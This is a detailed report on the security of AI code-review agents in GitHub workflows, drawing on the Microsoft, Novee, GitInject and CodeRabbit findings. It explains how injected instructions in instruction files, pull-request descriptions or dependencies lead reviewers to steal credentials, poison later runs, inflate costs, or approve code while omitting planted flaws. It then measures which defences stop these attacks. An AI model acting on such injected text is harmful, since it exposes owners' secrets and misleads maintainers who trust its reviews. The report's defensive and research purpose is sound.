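Microsoft ran the test in its own lab, with the action set to accept requests from people without write access. The company gives no success rate and reports no theft from an outside project. The researchers first had an AI model explore a live runner for an hour, but it found nothing. They found the flaw after giving the model the action's source code and directing its analysis. Owners who test a sandbox only by trying shell commands could miss similar flaws.

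Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April 2026, and Anthropic released a fix on 5 May in Claude Code 2.1.128. The file-reading tool now always blocks access to some files in `/proc`, the folder where Linux presents information about running processes, even if an owner's allow rule permits it.

This quick fix closed the route Microsoft had demonstrated but left the tool outside the shell's sandbox. It protects only the files Anthropic listed, so a cloud credential in the home directory or a token that the checkout step saved among the project's files needs other protection. Microsoft notes that the key would not have been in the tool's environment if the tool had run in the same sandboxed process as the shell. Moving the tool into that process would have addressed the cause more directly.

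### Integrity and confidentiality

Read-only access protects the integrity of data (nobody alters it without permission) but not its confidentiality (nobody learns it without permission). Microsoft's attack did not require changing any file on the runner, so even a perfect ban on writing would not have stopped Claude from reading the key.

Turning off the network makes theft harder, but the posted review can still include stolen data. Codex in a read-only sandbox cannot upload a stolen credential with a shell command, but it can quote one in its final message. In OpenAI's review example, a second job posts that message on the pull request.

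The example also leaves the checkout step's credential setting at its default, which stores the repository token in a file Codex can read. OpenAI's example for repairing failed builds avoids this with `persist-credentials: false`. The owner of a public project can add the same line to a review workflow. A repository token is short-lived, so it is usually less valuable to a thief than an API key, but the reviewer doesn't need it to read code.

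Removing a secret before the agent starts is more reliable than blocking every way of reading it. OpenAI does this in Codex cloud, the version that runs on OpenAI's servers. According to OpenAI, setup scripts can use the secrets an owner has configured, but the service removes those secrets before the agent phase. If an injected instruction then makes Codex search for them, it won't find them.

An owner cannot always arrange this on a GitHub runner, where one job may need several services. Microsoft recommends a separate key for each workflow, with as few rights as possible, and alerts for unusual use. These measures limit what a thief can do with a key and make the theft easier to notice, but they don't keep the key secret.

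### Novee's finding: one Codex run trusted another's file

An attacker can also influence a later step even when the sandbox enforces its limits correctly. Novee's Elad Meged found an example in OpenAI's own repository, where a workflow ran Codex twice in the same folder. Witts reports that the second run had more privileges. An injected instruction could make the first run write to AGENTS.md, the project instruction file, and the second run would then load the attacker's text as trusted guidance.

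NVIDIA's red team, which tests systems by attacking them, notes that Codex treats AGENTS.md as trusted context by design. An owner needs some way to give the agent standing instructions. The flaw in the harness was that it treated whatever was in the file as coming from the owner, even if someone else had changed it.

The sandbox's write limits did not cover AGENTS.md. In `workspace-write` mode, Codex can edit the project folder except for certain protected paths. OpenAI's May 2026 list of these paths included the `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` folders but not AGENTS.md. If the first run had had no write access, it could not have left the instruction behind.

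OpenAI responded by splitting its workflow into isolated jobs and documenting AGENTS.md as untrusted input. These changes protect only OpenAI's own repository, so other projects have to change their own workflows. The researchers warned that similar designs may still be vulnerable, according to eSecurity Planet.

Protecting AGENTS.md as well would have stopped this version of the attack, but an agent may have good reason to edit that file, and a later run may trust something else. Isolating the two jobs is a stronger fix, as long as the second doesn't copy the first's files and load them as guidance. In OpenAI's example for repairing failed builds, Codex has a token that can only read the repository, and it saves its edits as a patch, a file listing the changes. A second job, which doesn't run a model, applies the patch and opens a pull request. The patch could still contain a hostile AGENTS.md,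 but the second job doesn't load it as instructions.

Resuming a saved review carries the same risk in Codex as in Claude Code. OpenAI shows `codex exec resume --last` as a way to have Codex fix the problems a review found. The `--ephemeral` flag stops Codex from saving the review session to disk.

### What the sandbox has to cover

GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that everything in a GitHub action runs in the same trust domain by default. An unrestricted agent can interfere with MCP servers, read credentials and contact any host. A sandbox around the shell prevents only some of this. The limits must also cover the reviewer's file tools, its hooks and any MCP server on the runner for the whole reviewer to be read-only. The runner's operating system can't restrict an MCP server hosted elsewhere, so the owner has to remove any of that server's tools that can make changes.

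Anthropic offers its sandbox as a separate package, `sandbox-runtime`, which can enclose the entire Claude Code process. The operating system would then apply the same limits to the file-reading tool as to the shell. But the main process needs a key to call the model, and the sandbox doesn't hide a key already inside that process. A proxy outside the sandbox can hold the key instead, which keeps it hidden as long as the agent cannot read the proxy's memory or files.

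The ban on writing has to cover any file, cache or saved session that a later job will trust. It also has to start before untrusted code can alter the files Codex reads. NVIDIA's team studied a scenario in which a malicious dependency alters AGENTS.md while a project is being built. If that happens in a setup step before Codex starts, a read-only sandbox around Codex leaves the altered file in place, and Codex can still read it. The owner can avoid this by skipping the build, or by building the stranger's code in a separate job with no secrets and passing only the results to the reviewer as untrusted text.

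If the read-only label is meant to reassure owners about their secrets, the sandbox must restrict reads as well as writes. The reviewer should be able to open the project's files but not the runner's credentials, and it should be able to connect only to the model provider. For its own use of Codex, OpenAI allows only the `read-only` and `workspace-write` modes and blocks connections to unwanted destinations. A workflow should also stop if its sandbox cannot start, because otherwise the same configuration could be read-only on one runner and unrestricted on another.

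## GitInject: attacks and defences measured in live workflows

Most of the cases so far concern one product in one configuration, and few of the researchers give a success rate. Isbarov and colleagues used their test framework, GitInject, to run the same attacks against several AI workflows on GitHub. They repeated each attack and measured what the usual defences stop and what drawbacks those defences have.

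For each run, GitInject creates a public repository, adds the workflow under test and the secrets it needs, and opens a pull request or issue that contains the attack. GitHub then runs the workflow as it would for any other project. When the workflow finishes, GitInject checks the outcome and deletes the repository. The researchers owned every repository and paid for the model calls, so the tests put no outside project at risk.

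The GitInject researchers tried eleven attacks on five workflows from four providers: a Claude reviewer, a Claude workflow that sorts issues, a Codex reviewer, a Gemini assistant and a Cline assistant. All five came from published examples. The researchers changed only Gemini's trigger, to `pull_request_target`, so that the workflow would have access to secrets on pull requests from forks. Not every attack fits every workflow, so they tested 23 combinations, running each five times per model. Attacks worked against at least one model in 15 of the 23 combinations. On GitHub, the five runs always gave the same result.

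For attacks meant to steal a credential, GitInject looked for the credential in the repository's comments. A misleading review leaves no such trace, so the model Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview judged whether the review had missed the planted defect. The researchers checked each judgement themselves.

### What simulators miss

Many tests of prompt injection simulate the agent's tools instead of running them. Isbarov and colleagues compared three simulators with live runs on GitHub, using the same 69 combinations of attack, model and task. The attack worked on GitHub in 14 of the 69 combinations. AgentDojo, the best of the simulators, predicted only four of those successes. It also predicted success in eight combinations where the attack failed on GitHub.

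The other two simulators, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, missed all 14 successful attacks. They still matched the live results more often than AgentDojo did (79.7% against 73.9%), because they predicted that every attack would fail and most did.

The simulator misses attacks that depend on details of the real runner. On GitHub, the checkout step may have saved the repository token in a file, where an agent that follows an injected instruction can find it. A simulated shell has no such file, so the agent finds nothing and the simulator records a failed attack. The simulator raises false alarms when it lets the agent read a variable or contact a server that the real sandbox blocks.

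GitHub's own rules can also determine whether an attack works. Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggested attacking a workflow that repairs failing tests by putting an instruction in an error message. In all five runs from the repository owner's account, the attack got Claude to move a release tag to unreviewed code. When the attack came from an outside fork, the workflow never started, because GitHub leaves out information that the workflow checks first. A simulator would have reported a serious flaw even though outsiders cannot exploit it.

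AgentDojo's ten misses don't fairly measure its general accuracy, because the 69 combinations came from only ten injection tasks, and the researchers had built six of those around things that exist only on a real runner. But Microsoft's attack on Claude Code Action also depended on details of this kind.

### Instructions from an unmerged pull request

The study's central finding is about the project instruction files that Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI load before a review begins (CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md and GEMINI.md respectively). In a `pull_request` run, the checkout step normally copies the project as it would look after the merge, including any instruction file an outside contributor has added. Because that file is where the owner's would be, the tool loads it as the owner's guidance, even though nobody has accepted the change.

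In the hypothetical date library, the stranger's request to run a setup script was in a code comment. If it were in a new CLAUDE.md instead, Claude would receive it as one of the project's rules.

The researchers used instruction files both to steal credentials and to manipulate review verdicts. In a test of verdict manipulation, a pull request added a module to protect a website from forged requests. The module compared secret tokens in a way that takes slightly longer the more characters match, which can help an attacker guess a token. The accompanying CLAUDE.md stated that a separate security team handled such comparisons. Claude wrote that the comparison was handled appropriately and raised only points unrelated to security. In a control run without the file, Claude reported the flaw.

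The researchers also put the same instructions in the pull request's description, to separate the effect of the route from the effect of the wording. The table shows how many attacks worked against each model, excluding the attack that runs up the model bill. The OpenAI models have fewer attacks in the first column because the Codex workflow doesn't handle issues.

| Model | Through a description or issue | Through an instruction file |
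|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Seven of the nine models followed the instruction file. Tests on those seven gave 14 direct comparisons between attacks placed in the file and attacks placed in the description. In ten comparisons, the attack worked only through the file, and in the other four it worked through both. The exact wording made little difference. With Sonnet 4.5, ten rewordings of each of two attacks all worked through the file and all failed through the description.

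Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both routes, so a model can learn to distrust such a file. But Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the most capable Gemini model in the study, followed the file's instructions both times. The study can't separate the effects of training, capability and the vendor's prompt, so an owner can't assume the next model will resist.

Isbarov and colleagues argue that the weakness will outlast individual fixes, because an instruction file is only useful if the agent trusts it. That is true of the owner's file, but the harness could load it from the default branch instead of the stranger's, as GitHub does with the workflow file under `pull_request_target`. The stranger's version would then reach the model only as lines in the diff. A pull request that updates the instructions would be reviewed under the old ones, which is a small drawback. Claude Code can also be run with the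 `--bare` flag, which skips loading CLAUDE.md.

A stranger can use this route only against a fairly permissive workflow. The Claude and Codex reviewers in the study ran under `pull_request`, where a run from a fork normally gets no model key, and neither action runs for outsiders by default. Under `pull_request_target` the secrets are present, but the default checkout contains the owner's instruction file, so the attack works only if the workflow also fetches the fork's files. The owners at risk are those who have lifted these restrictions to get outside contributions reviewed automatically.

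### The same attacks on GitLab and Hugging Face

The researchers adapted two of the Claude attacks, token theft and verdict manipulation, for GitLab and Hugging Face. They wrote both workflows themselves, so the results don't apply to GitLab's own AI product.

Both attacks worked through CLAUDE.md in all five runs on all three platforms. They failed every time through the description on GitHub and GitLab, but on Hugging Face the theft worked that way in all five runs and the verdict manipulation in one. The researchers suspect that their Hugging Face agent gave the description the same authority as the instruction file, but they didn't inspect the agent to confirm this.

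### What the defences stopped

The researchers then tested defences against the nine attacks that arrive by pull request. With no defence, all nine succeeded, so the test measures how much a defence helps when the model follows the injected instruction. They also gave the reviewers five ordinary tasks, such as finding vulnerable code, noticing missing tests and checking that a fix works.

| Defence | Benign tasks completed (of 5) | Attacks succeeding (of 9) | What still succeeded |
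|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 9 | Everything |
| Not storing the checkout credential | 5 | 6 | Theft of the Gemini key, four verdict manipulations, running up the bill |
| Tool restriction | 4 | 5 | Four verdict manipulations, running up the bill |
| Removing .md files from the checkout | 4 | 3 | Both attacks through the description, running up the bill |
| Author filter | 4 | 0 | Nothing in this set |
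| Advisory-only permissions | 4 | 9 | Everything, but the agent cannot merge |
| First three combined | 4 | 2 | Verdict manipulation through the description, running up the bill |
| Those three plus the author filter | 3 | 0 | Nothing in this set |

Adding one line to the workflow, `persist-credentials: false`, prevents the credential from being stored. This stopped three thefts of the repository token and didn't cause any benign task to fail. It didn't protect the Gemini key, because Gemini CLI holds that key in its own process.

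Removing Markdown files stopped all six attacks that used an instruction file, but only because those files were in Markdown. Gemini CLI also loads custom commands from TOML files, and Claude Code Action supports custom tools written in Python or TypeScript. GitInject didn't test either as a route for injection. An owner who removes files by type would have to keep up with every new format the vendors add.

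The score for advisory-only permissions, which let the agent comment on a pull request but not merge it, understates their benefit. The researchers counted an attack as successful if it still reached its original goal, so a misleading review counted even if nobody merged the code. On a project that merges whatever the reviewer approves, removing the agent's ability to merge would prevent the worst result of a false approval, but it would not help if an attack stole a credential.

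### What tool restriction buys and costs

Removing the agent's access to shell commands stopped all four credential thefts, including the theft of the Gemini key. The model still received the instruction file as trusted guidance, but the agent could no longer run the commands the attack required.

The owner has to remove the shell, because a short pre-approval list doesn't block access to it. Before the restriction, the Claude reviewer's list contained only a tool for inline comments and three commands for viewing and commenting on pull requests. The theft still worked in all five runs with both Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, likely because Claude Code has a built-in list of read-only commands that need no pre-approval.

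Restricting tools made one of the five benign tasks fail because it needed the shell. Owners who expect their reviewer to run tests would lose an important part of the review, though those whose reviewer only reads code would lose little. Broader evidence on review quality is a better guide to that loss than a single task.

Removing Markdown files also lost one task, but combining the two defences with `persist-credentials: false` lost only one in total, apparently because both defences lose the same task. Isbarov and colleagues recommend this combination as the baseline for a fully automated reviewer that accepts outside contributions.

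The four thefts in the test relied on shell commands, and the researchers don't claim that restricting tools blocks every way to get a credential. Microsoft's case showed that a file-reading tool can also expose one. Combining the restriction with `persist-credentials: false` protects the repository token from both shell commands and file-reading tools, because the token is no longer in the project's files.

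### Why verdict manipulation survives

A reviewer can leave out a finding without using a tool. In the manipulated reviews, the agent read the code and posted an ordinary comment, just as it would in an honest review, so the harness had no forbidden request to block. A scan for credentials would have found none.

Removing Markdown files stopped the three manipulations that used an instruction file. The fourth used a fake notice about an internal audit, placed in the description of the change, to tell the reviewer to approve it. This worked against GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, but not against the other six models. A workflow could leave the description out of the prompt, but the reviewer would lose the author's explanation of the change, and an attacker could make the same claim in a code comment.

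In the researchers' control run, Claude found the flaw when the instruction file was absent. This suggests that an owner could catch some attacks by running a second review without project instructions and comparing the findings. That would roughly double the cost, and it wouldn't help against a misleading claim in the diff. For code that matters, Isbarov and colleagues recommend that a person review whatever the AI approves.

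### Running up the model bill

The provider charges for each call to the model, whether or not the agent has tools, so a stranger can cost the owner money by submitting a very long description that asks for a very long answer. Claude Code Action adds to the cost by resending the whole conversation at every step the agent takes.

In the test with Claude Opus 4.7, such a pull request cost $1.11 when the model followed the instructions and $0.32 when it refused. One hundred of them would cost between $32 and $111 and use 400 minutes of GitHub's computing time. That isn't much for a company, and $1.11 is well below the $7.90 median for GitHub's most thorough Copilot reviews. A volunteer project would notice the expense sooner, especially if someone automated the attack.

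This attack succeeded against every provider, even with models that refused the other instructions, because the agent is only told to keep working. An owner can limit the damage by checking the size of the input before calling the model, but this also rejects large legitimate pull requests.

### Author filters and human approval

An author filter starts the reviewer only for people on a trusted list, such as the project's members. It stopped all nine attacks because they came from people who weren't on the list, so any defence that ignores outsiders would have stopped them too.

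The filter prevented only one of the five benign tasks, which probably understates how much legitimate work it would block in practice. On a public project where strangers submit most of the changes, it would remove most of the automatic reviews. The filter also doesn't help once someone has merged a hostile instruction file, because the harness would then load that file when it reviews a trusted colleague's work.

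Human approval keeps the service available to outside contributors, but with a delay. GitHub can hold their runs until a maintainer approves them. The agent doesn't start until then, so it can't leak a credential, write a misleading review or add to the bill. Once approved, it runs with the same permissions and reads the same untrusted text as it would without the approval step. Isbarov and colleagues therefore treat approval as a different kind of service and give it no score.

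How much approval helps depends on what the maintainer checks before starting the AI reviewer. A new or changed instruction file appears in the pull request's list of files, so a maintainer who knows to look for it should find it quickly. If the maintainer has to search all of a long diff for hidden instructions first, the AI reviewer is less useful.

### How much five runs can show

An attack that failed in all five runs might still work sometimes. By the researchers' 95% intervals, its true success rate could be as high as 43.4%, and the rate for an attack that succeeded in all five runs could be as low as 56.6%.

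Five test runs can miss an attack that works only some of the time, which matters because a stranger can open more than one pull request. An attack that works 10% of the time has a 59% chance of failing in all five runs, but a 65% chance of working at least once over ten pull requests. The results for attacks through the instruction file are more convincing than a single set of five runs because they recur across models, rewordings and platforms.

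The defence table covers five benign tasks and nine attacks, so a difference of one task may mean very little. The researchers also chose the attacks, whereas a real attacker who knew which defence was in place could adapt to it. Not storing a credential should still work well against such an attacker, because the file no longer contains the token, but removing one type of file is easier to get around.

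GitInject also can't show how many projects are exposed. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) gives some idea of how slowly fixes spread. Its detection tool reported 519 places where untrusted text could dangerously influence an AI workflow. These included 93 workflows copied from an old version of GitHub's template for summarising issues, which GitHub had since fixed. Those workflows don't review code, but owners often copy review workflows from templates too.

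### Models released since

The newest Claude model GitInject tested as a reviewer was Opus 4.7. Anthropic has since published injection results for later models in its system cards, the safety reports it releases with each model. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports tests with an automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan. The attacker practised on earlier models in 40 coding scenarios, then made 200 attempts per scenario against the newer ones. The table gives the results for models that reasoned at length before acting. A "probe" is a separate check that looks for injected instructions in a tool's output before the model acts on it.

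| Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success (of 40) | Attempts, with probes | Scenarios, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 | 2.09% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 | 0.18% | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 7 | 0.09% | 5 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 8 | 0.41% | 11 |

Opus 5 resisted attacks much better than Opus 4.8, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in about a third of the scenarios. Anthropic notes that real attackers rarely get so many attempts and don't know the target system. These limits apply less to a public GitHub project, where anyone can read the workflow file and practise on a copy of it.

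A perfect score against a handful of fixed attacks can't establish that a model is safe. Opus 4.7 refused every GitInject attack except the one on the bill. When the later Opus 4.8 acted without reasoning at length, Gray Swan's attacker succeeded in 17.44% of attempts and in 38 of the 40 scenarios. The two tests are too different to show that Opus 4.8 is the weaker model. According to VentureBeat, the older Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in an earlier coding test.

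A second Gray Swan test, built with the British and American government AI institutes, measures how often an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives a rate of 0.3% for coding. In about half of those coding runs, a safety filter had passed the request to Opus 4.8, so the figure describes the product more than the new model. Across coding, tool use and computer use together, Fable 5.1's rate was 1.0%, compared with 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% for most others. These comparisons come from Anthropic, and the results depend heavily on the set of attacks. Opus 5's rate rose from 2.0% in July to 4.8% in September, after Gray Swan had added new scenarios and attacks and changed the test conditions.

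Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model matches or outperforms Opus 5 on every injection test, but is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports that Haiku 5.5 has improved as well, which matters for projects that pay for each review and choose a cheap model.

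These results suggest that an instruction in a description or diff is less likely to get a recent Claude model to steal a credential, but they are much less relevant to GitInject's central finding. The Opus 5 card defines prompt injection as a malicious instruction hidden in tool results, and the probes inspect those same results. A project instruction file, however, usually reaches the model as guidance that the harness has already loaded. Gray Swan's second test also covers harmful actions such as data theft and destruction, so a model could score very well on it and still omit a planted flaw from a review.

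A newer model also helps an owner only if the workflow uses it. A workflow set to use an older model, or a model from a provider with weaker results, may still be open to the attacks that GitInject confirmed.

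## What a reviewer gains by reading the repository and running code

GitInject's five ordinary tasks are too few to show how much worse a review becomes when the reviewer loses shell access. Benchmarks of review agents and OpenAI's work on its own reviewer provide better evidence, although neither fully separates the effect of running code from the effect of reading it.

### One bug, three reviewers

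Suppose an honest contributor to the date library replaces a few lines of arithmetic with a call to an existing helper function, in a file that the pull request doesn't change. The helper takes a time zone and a moment and returns the zone's difference from UTC. To save work, it stores what it looks up for each zone and reuses it in later calls, whatever the date.

London is level with UTC in January and an hour ahead in July. If a program looks up a January date first and then 23:30 UTC on 10 July, the helper may reuse the winter value. The library would then give the date in London as 10 July instead of 11 July. Whether this happens depends on an installed time-zone package whose code is not in the repository. Storing what the package returns causes the bug if it is a fixed number of hours, but is harmless if it is a rule that adjusts to the date.

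A reviewer that sees only the diff has no reason to object, because the call passes a time zone and a moment to a function with a sensible name. A reviewer that can search the repository can open the helper, notice that it stores results by zone alone, and report a possible bug. If it can also run code, it can confirm the bug with a short test that uses a January date followed by a July date. The project's existing tests would miss the bug if none of them uses dates from two seasons in the same run.

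| Access | Defects it can confirm | Defects it cannot confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Diff only | A reversed condition or a password in the changed lines | A caller elsewhere that relies on the old behaviour |
| Diff and repository search | A caller that passes arguments in the old order; a second copy of an existing function | Behaviour that depends on an installed package or the operating system |
| Search and running code | A failed build, a crash, a wrong result | Poor design, or a fault that no test triggers |

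More access can also prevent false alarms, for example when a test shows that a suspected crash doesn't happen.

### Reading helps when the reviewer chooses what to read

*SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) tested eight models on 350 pull requests, using three fixed prompts with different amounts of context, and found that more context made reviews worse. When the prompt contained the diff, a summary and basic details of the change, the models found 15% to 31% of the issues that human reviewers had raised. All eight did worse when the prompt also included surrounding code, and worse again when it included information about the tests.

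This is weak evidence against repository access. The models could not search or run anything, and Kumar's software chose the extra text. Kumar suggests that longer prompts dilute the model's attention, but the prompts grew only from about 2,000 to 2,500 tokens, so length alone seems an unlikely cause. The study also gives two different figures, 40% and 21.4%, for the share of pull requests whose problems depend on surrounding code. This makes its breakdown by type of problem hard to use.

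*AACR-Bench* (2026) describes a related failure when search software picked snippets of the repository before the model started. If the snippets were irrelevant, the model reliably caught only what the diff showed, such as spelling mistakes and style violations. An agent that looks up code as it needs it can avoid this problem. In the date library, it could follow the call to the helper instead of receiving whichever files look most similar to the diff.

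In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested agents that work this way. They collected 1,800 past changes that had introduced a bug people later confirmed, with 1,000 from 98 public projects and 800 from two repositories at a large company. They gave the agent the description, the diff and a copy of the repository in which it could run commands, but did not tell it that the change contained a bug. Three models then judged whether any of the agent's findings matched the known bug.

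On the public projects, the best agent used Claude Opus 5 and included the known bug among its top five findings in 71.9% of reviews. It caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had found before the merge and 64.2% of those that people found only afterwards. On average, a review cost $2.97 and took about ten minutes.

The agents' odds of catching a bug were 2.6 times as high if it was visible in the diff, after adjusting for the size of the change and other factors. Only 46.1% of the bugs in the public projects and 22.8% of those in the company's repositories were visible in the diff. The agents did up to 25.5% worse on the company's code, but the difference in visibility explained only a fifth of that gap.

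Across six leading models, the agent opened the file with the defect in 95.6% of runs but diagnosed the bug correctly in only 56.2%. In one change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the change's description both stated what the condition was supposed to do. The contributor's text misled the models even though it wasn't an attack. Testing the condition might have exposed the mistake.

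### How much running code adds

No published study appears to have removed only a pull-request reviewer's ability to run code and measured the difference. The agents that Yang and colleagues tested could all run code, but did so in only 8% of their turns and spent 75% on reading and searching. The share of turns doesn't measure how much running code contributes, because a single test can settle a question that twenty file reads leave open.

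Two examples show what running code can contribute to a review. In a change to yt-dlp, a program that downloads videos, Opus 5 fetched about 25 archived web pages and ran the new code on them. It reported that, for livestream pages, the code gave a usable result in only two of nine cases. In a change to GitExtensions, a Windows program for working with Git, Opus 5 installed Microsoft's development kit and ran a small build to prove that the finished product lacked a needed file. Other models missed both bugs.

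Finding the yt-dlp bug also required a network connection, which the researchers had restricted but evidently not blocked completely. Letting the reviewer run code in a sandbox with no network would keep some of the benefit, but the reviewer would probably miss this bug.

The closest thing to a clean test is *FactReview* (2026), which checks the claims in research papers and runs the accompanying code where there is any. On 28 papers with code, removing this step lowered coverage, roughly the share of claims the system could settle, from 80.0% to 76.8%. It also raised the rate at which the system wrongly accepted claims from 6.5% to 8.0%. Both changes are in the expected direction but small, and checking a paper's results is too different from reviewing a diff to apply these figures to code review.

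An owner who removes the shell can try to make up for the loss with a newer model, a different prompt or more reasoning effort. In the public projects, replacing Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 5 raised detection from 47.7% to 71.9%. Prompting for more comprehensive findings raised it by up to 5.8 percentage points and cost about 10% more, but hardly helped Opus 5. Raising a small OpenAI model from low to maximum reasoning effort increased detection from about 36% to 57%, at 23 times the cost. Yang and colleagues measured all these gains in agents that could run code, so a reviewer without a shell might gain less.

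### False alarms

Yang and colleagues measured how many known bugs an agent found, but not how many of its other findings were wrong. This limits comparisons between models, because Opus 5 produced about six findings per review and Opus 4.8 fewer than three. Within the top five findings, Opus 5 caught about 72% of the bugs and Opus 4.8 about 58%. With only the top finding counted, they caught about 42% and 39%. Much of the improvement therefore came from additional findings, each of which a maintainer has to check.

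OpenAI's *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-5 given only the diff with GPT-5 given access to the repository and the ability to run code. People judged the model's comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. With the extra access, the model caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. Training a model specifically for code review improved the results further.

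This is the most direct evidence that a reviewer with more permissions does better work. But OpenAI added repository access and execution together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. A summary of a talk by Trębacz (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, says that repository-wide context gives a significant advantage over the diff alone. It doesn't mention execution in that comparison, which is a slight hint that reading matters more. OpenAI also sells the reviewer, and the written account doesn't quantify the improvement.

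Trębacz and colleagues give a formula for deciding whether a comment is worth posting:

*value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm*

Suppose a correct warning about the date library's helper saves an hour, checking the warning takes ten minutes, and a false alarm wastes another twenty. If the reviewer has only read the helper and is 30% sure, the expected value of raising the warning is 18 − 10 − 14, a loss of six minutes. If the reviewer has run a test that returned the wrong date, it can be nearly certain, and the expected value rises to about 50 minutes. A reviewer without a shell couldn't run that test, so it would have to stay silent or risk bothering the maintainer for nothing.

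*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) studies models that judge whether code meets its requirements without running any tests, and reports systematic overcorrection, a tendency to find fault with correct code. It links this bias to requests for explanations and fixes, which most review prompts include. The owner of a read-only reviewer may be able to reduce the bias by changing the prompt.

OpenAI counts how often its deployed reviewer's comments lead to a code change. In OpenAI's own projects, authors changed their code after 52.7% of comments. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex in the cloud, and 46% of those comments led to a change. Many comments therefore seem useful, but authors sometimes change correct code to satisfy a reviewer, or ignore a valid warning. The figures also don't measure what the reviewer missed, and OpenAI warns teams not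 to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

Some problems remain hard to find at any level of access. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) found that automated reviewers rarely comment on maintainability, design or documentation. In one example, a human reviewer suggested changing how the code detected where a program was running, to match the rest of the project. Running the code would not have revealed the inconsistency. The paper suggests writing such conventions down in files like AGENTS.md. This would help the automated reviewer, but would also give it more reason to trust a file that strangers may be able to change.

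### What current reviewers may read and run

GitHub has made that kind of change easier. GitHub's *Copilot code review customization and configurability improvements* (2026) announced in July that Copilot now loads project instructions from the pull request's own branch instead of the branch it would merge into, so teams can test new instructions before merging them. The change covers AGENTS.md, and Copilot now also loads CLAUDE.md and GEMINI.md. But GitInject's most successful attacks depended on a harness loading unmerged instruction files, and GitHub's documentation mentions no exception for forks. GitInject did not test Copilot, so it is unclear how well Copilot would resist these attacks.

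According to GitHub, someone with their own Copilot licence can by default request a review on a project that didn't provide the licence, but the project's owner can limit requests to authorised users. The owner can also let Copilot's approval count towards the approvals a change needs before merging. This feature is still in public preview and is off by default. Turning it on while outsiders can request reviews makes it more dangerous if someone manipulates Copilot's verdict, because a false approval would then count towards a requirement meant to protect the project.

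Copilot reads the whole repository and can use MCP servers, including two that GitHub turns on by default. GitHub's *Copilot code review now runs on an agentic architecture* (2026) claims that the wider context gives better findings with less noise, but offers no figures. Owners can add setup steps that install dependencies and tools. If GitHub Actions is unavailable, Copilot still reviews the change but doesn't gather context from the rest of the project, so the review may be weaker.

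Since July, Copilot's reviewer has run behind a firewall by default, except on machines that the owner runs. GitHub's *Customize the firewall* explains that the firewall covers only processes the agent starts through its shell tool, not MCP servers or setup steps. If a setup step installs packages chosen by the contributor, the packages' installation scripts can use the network freely. GitHub's *Configure runners* tells owners who run reviews on their own machines to restrict network access separately.

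Anthropic's managed review service, which is separate from Claude Code Action, runs several agents on Anthropic's infrastructure. Anthropic's *Code Review* states that the service reads the repository and can write only comments and check results when reviewing, although installing its GitHub app grants broader permissions that other Claude features use. A final step checks each suspected bug against "actual code behavior", but Anthropic doesn't specify whether that means running the code. Reviews take 20 minutes and cost $15 to $25 on average. The service never approves or blocks a change by itself.

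Developers who use Claude Code locally should check old scripts that call `/review`. The command used to run a read-only review of a pull request, but since version 2.1.223 it has been another name for `/code-review`, which can also edit files if the user adds `--fix`. Anthropic no longer describes the command as read-only, so a script that needs this limit should set it with tool restrictions.

| Reviewer | Reads | Runs | Can change |
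|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | The repository, MCP sources and the pull request's instruction files | The owner's setup steps and the agent's tools | Comments; approvals if the owner allows them; can pass fixes to another agent |
| Anthropic Code Review | The repository and its instruction files | Not specified | Comments and check results |
| OpenAI Codex | The repository | Code, to test its findings | Comments |
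| CodeRabbit, as of 2025 | The repository | Dozens of code checkers | Comments; its GitHub app could also write code |

### Code checkers that run the contributor's code

Tests and builds run a contributor's code even if the model follows no injected instructions. Many code checkers only read the files they inspect, but some also run the contributor's code by loading plug-ins or executing configuration files from the project.

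In January 2025, a pull request could make the AI review service CodeRabbit run code on its own server. *How We Exploited CodeRabbit* (Amiet, 2025) describes how the security company Kudelski Security found this problem. CodeRabbit ran existing code checkers on each pull request alongside its AI review. One of them, RuboCop, checks Ruby programs and lets teams add their own rules, so a project's configuration can make it load more Ruby code from the project. Amiet submitted a pull request to a private test repository, and CodeRabbit's server ran the code in it.

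CodeRabbit's review warned that the pull request contained a critical security risk while the server was running the pull request's code. The AI model had nothing to do with the failure, so a better model would not have stopped the attack.

CodeRabbit normally isolated such tools in a sandbox, but it had deployed RuboCop outside it. The RuboCop process had the company's credentials in its environment variables, including a database password, keys for several model providers and the private key of CodeRabbit's GitHub app. With the app's private key, an attacker could have acted as CodeRabbit on any GitHub repository where customers had installed it, and could have copied private code or replaced the files that a project offers for download. The app could not edit workflow files, which would have limited the damage somewhat.

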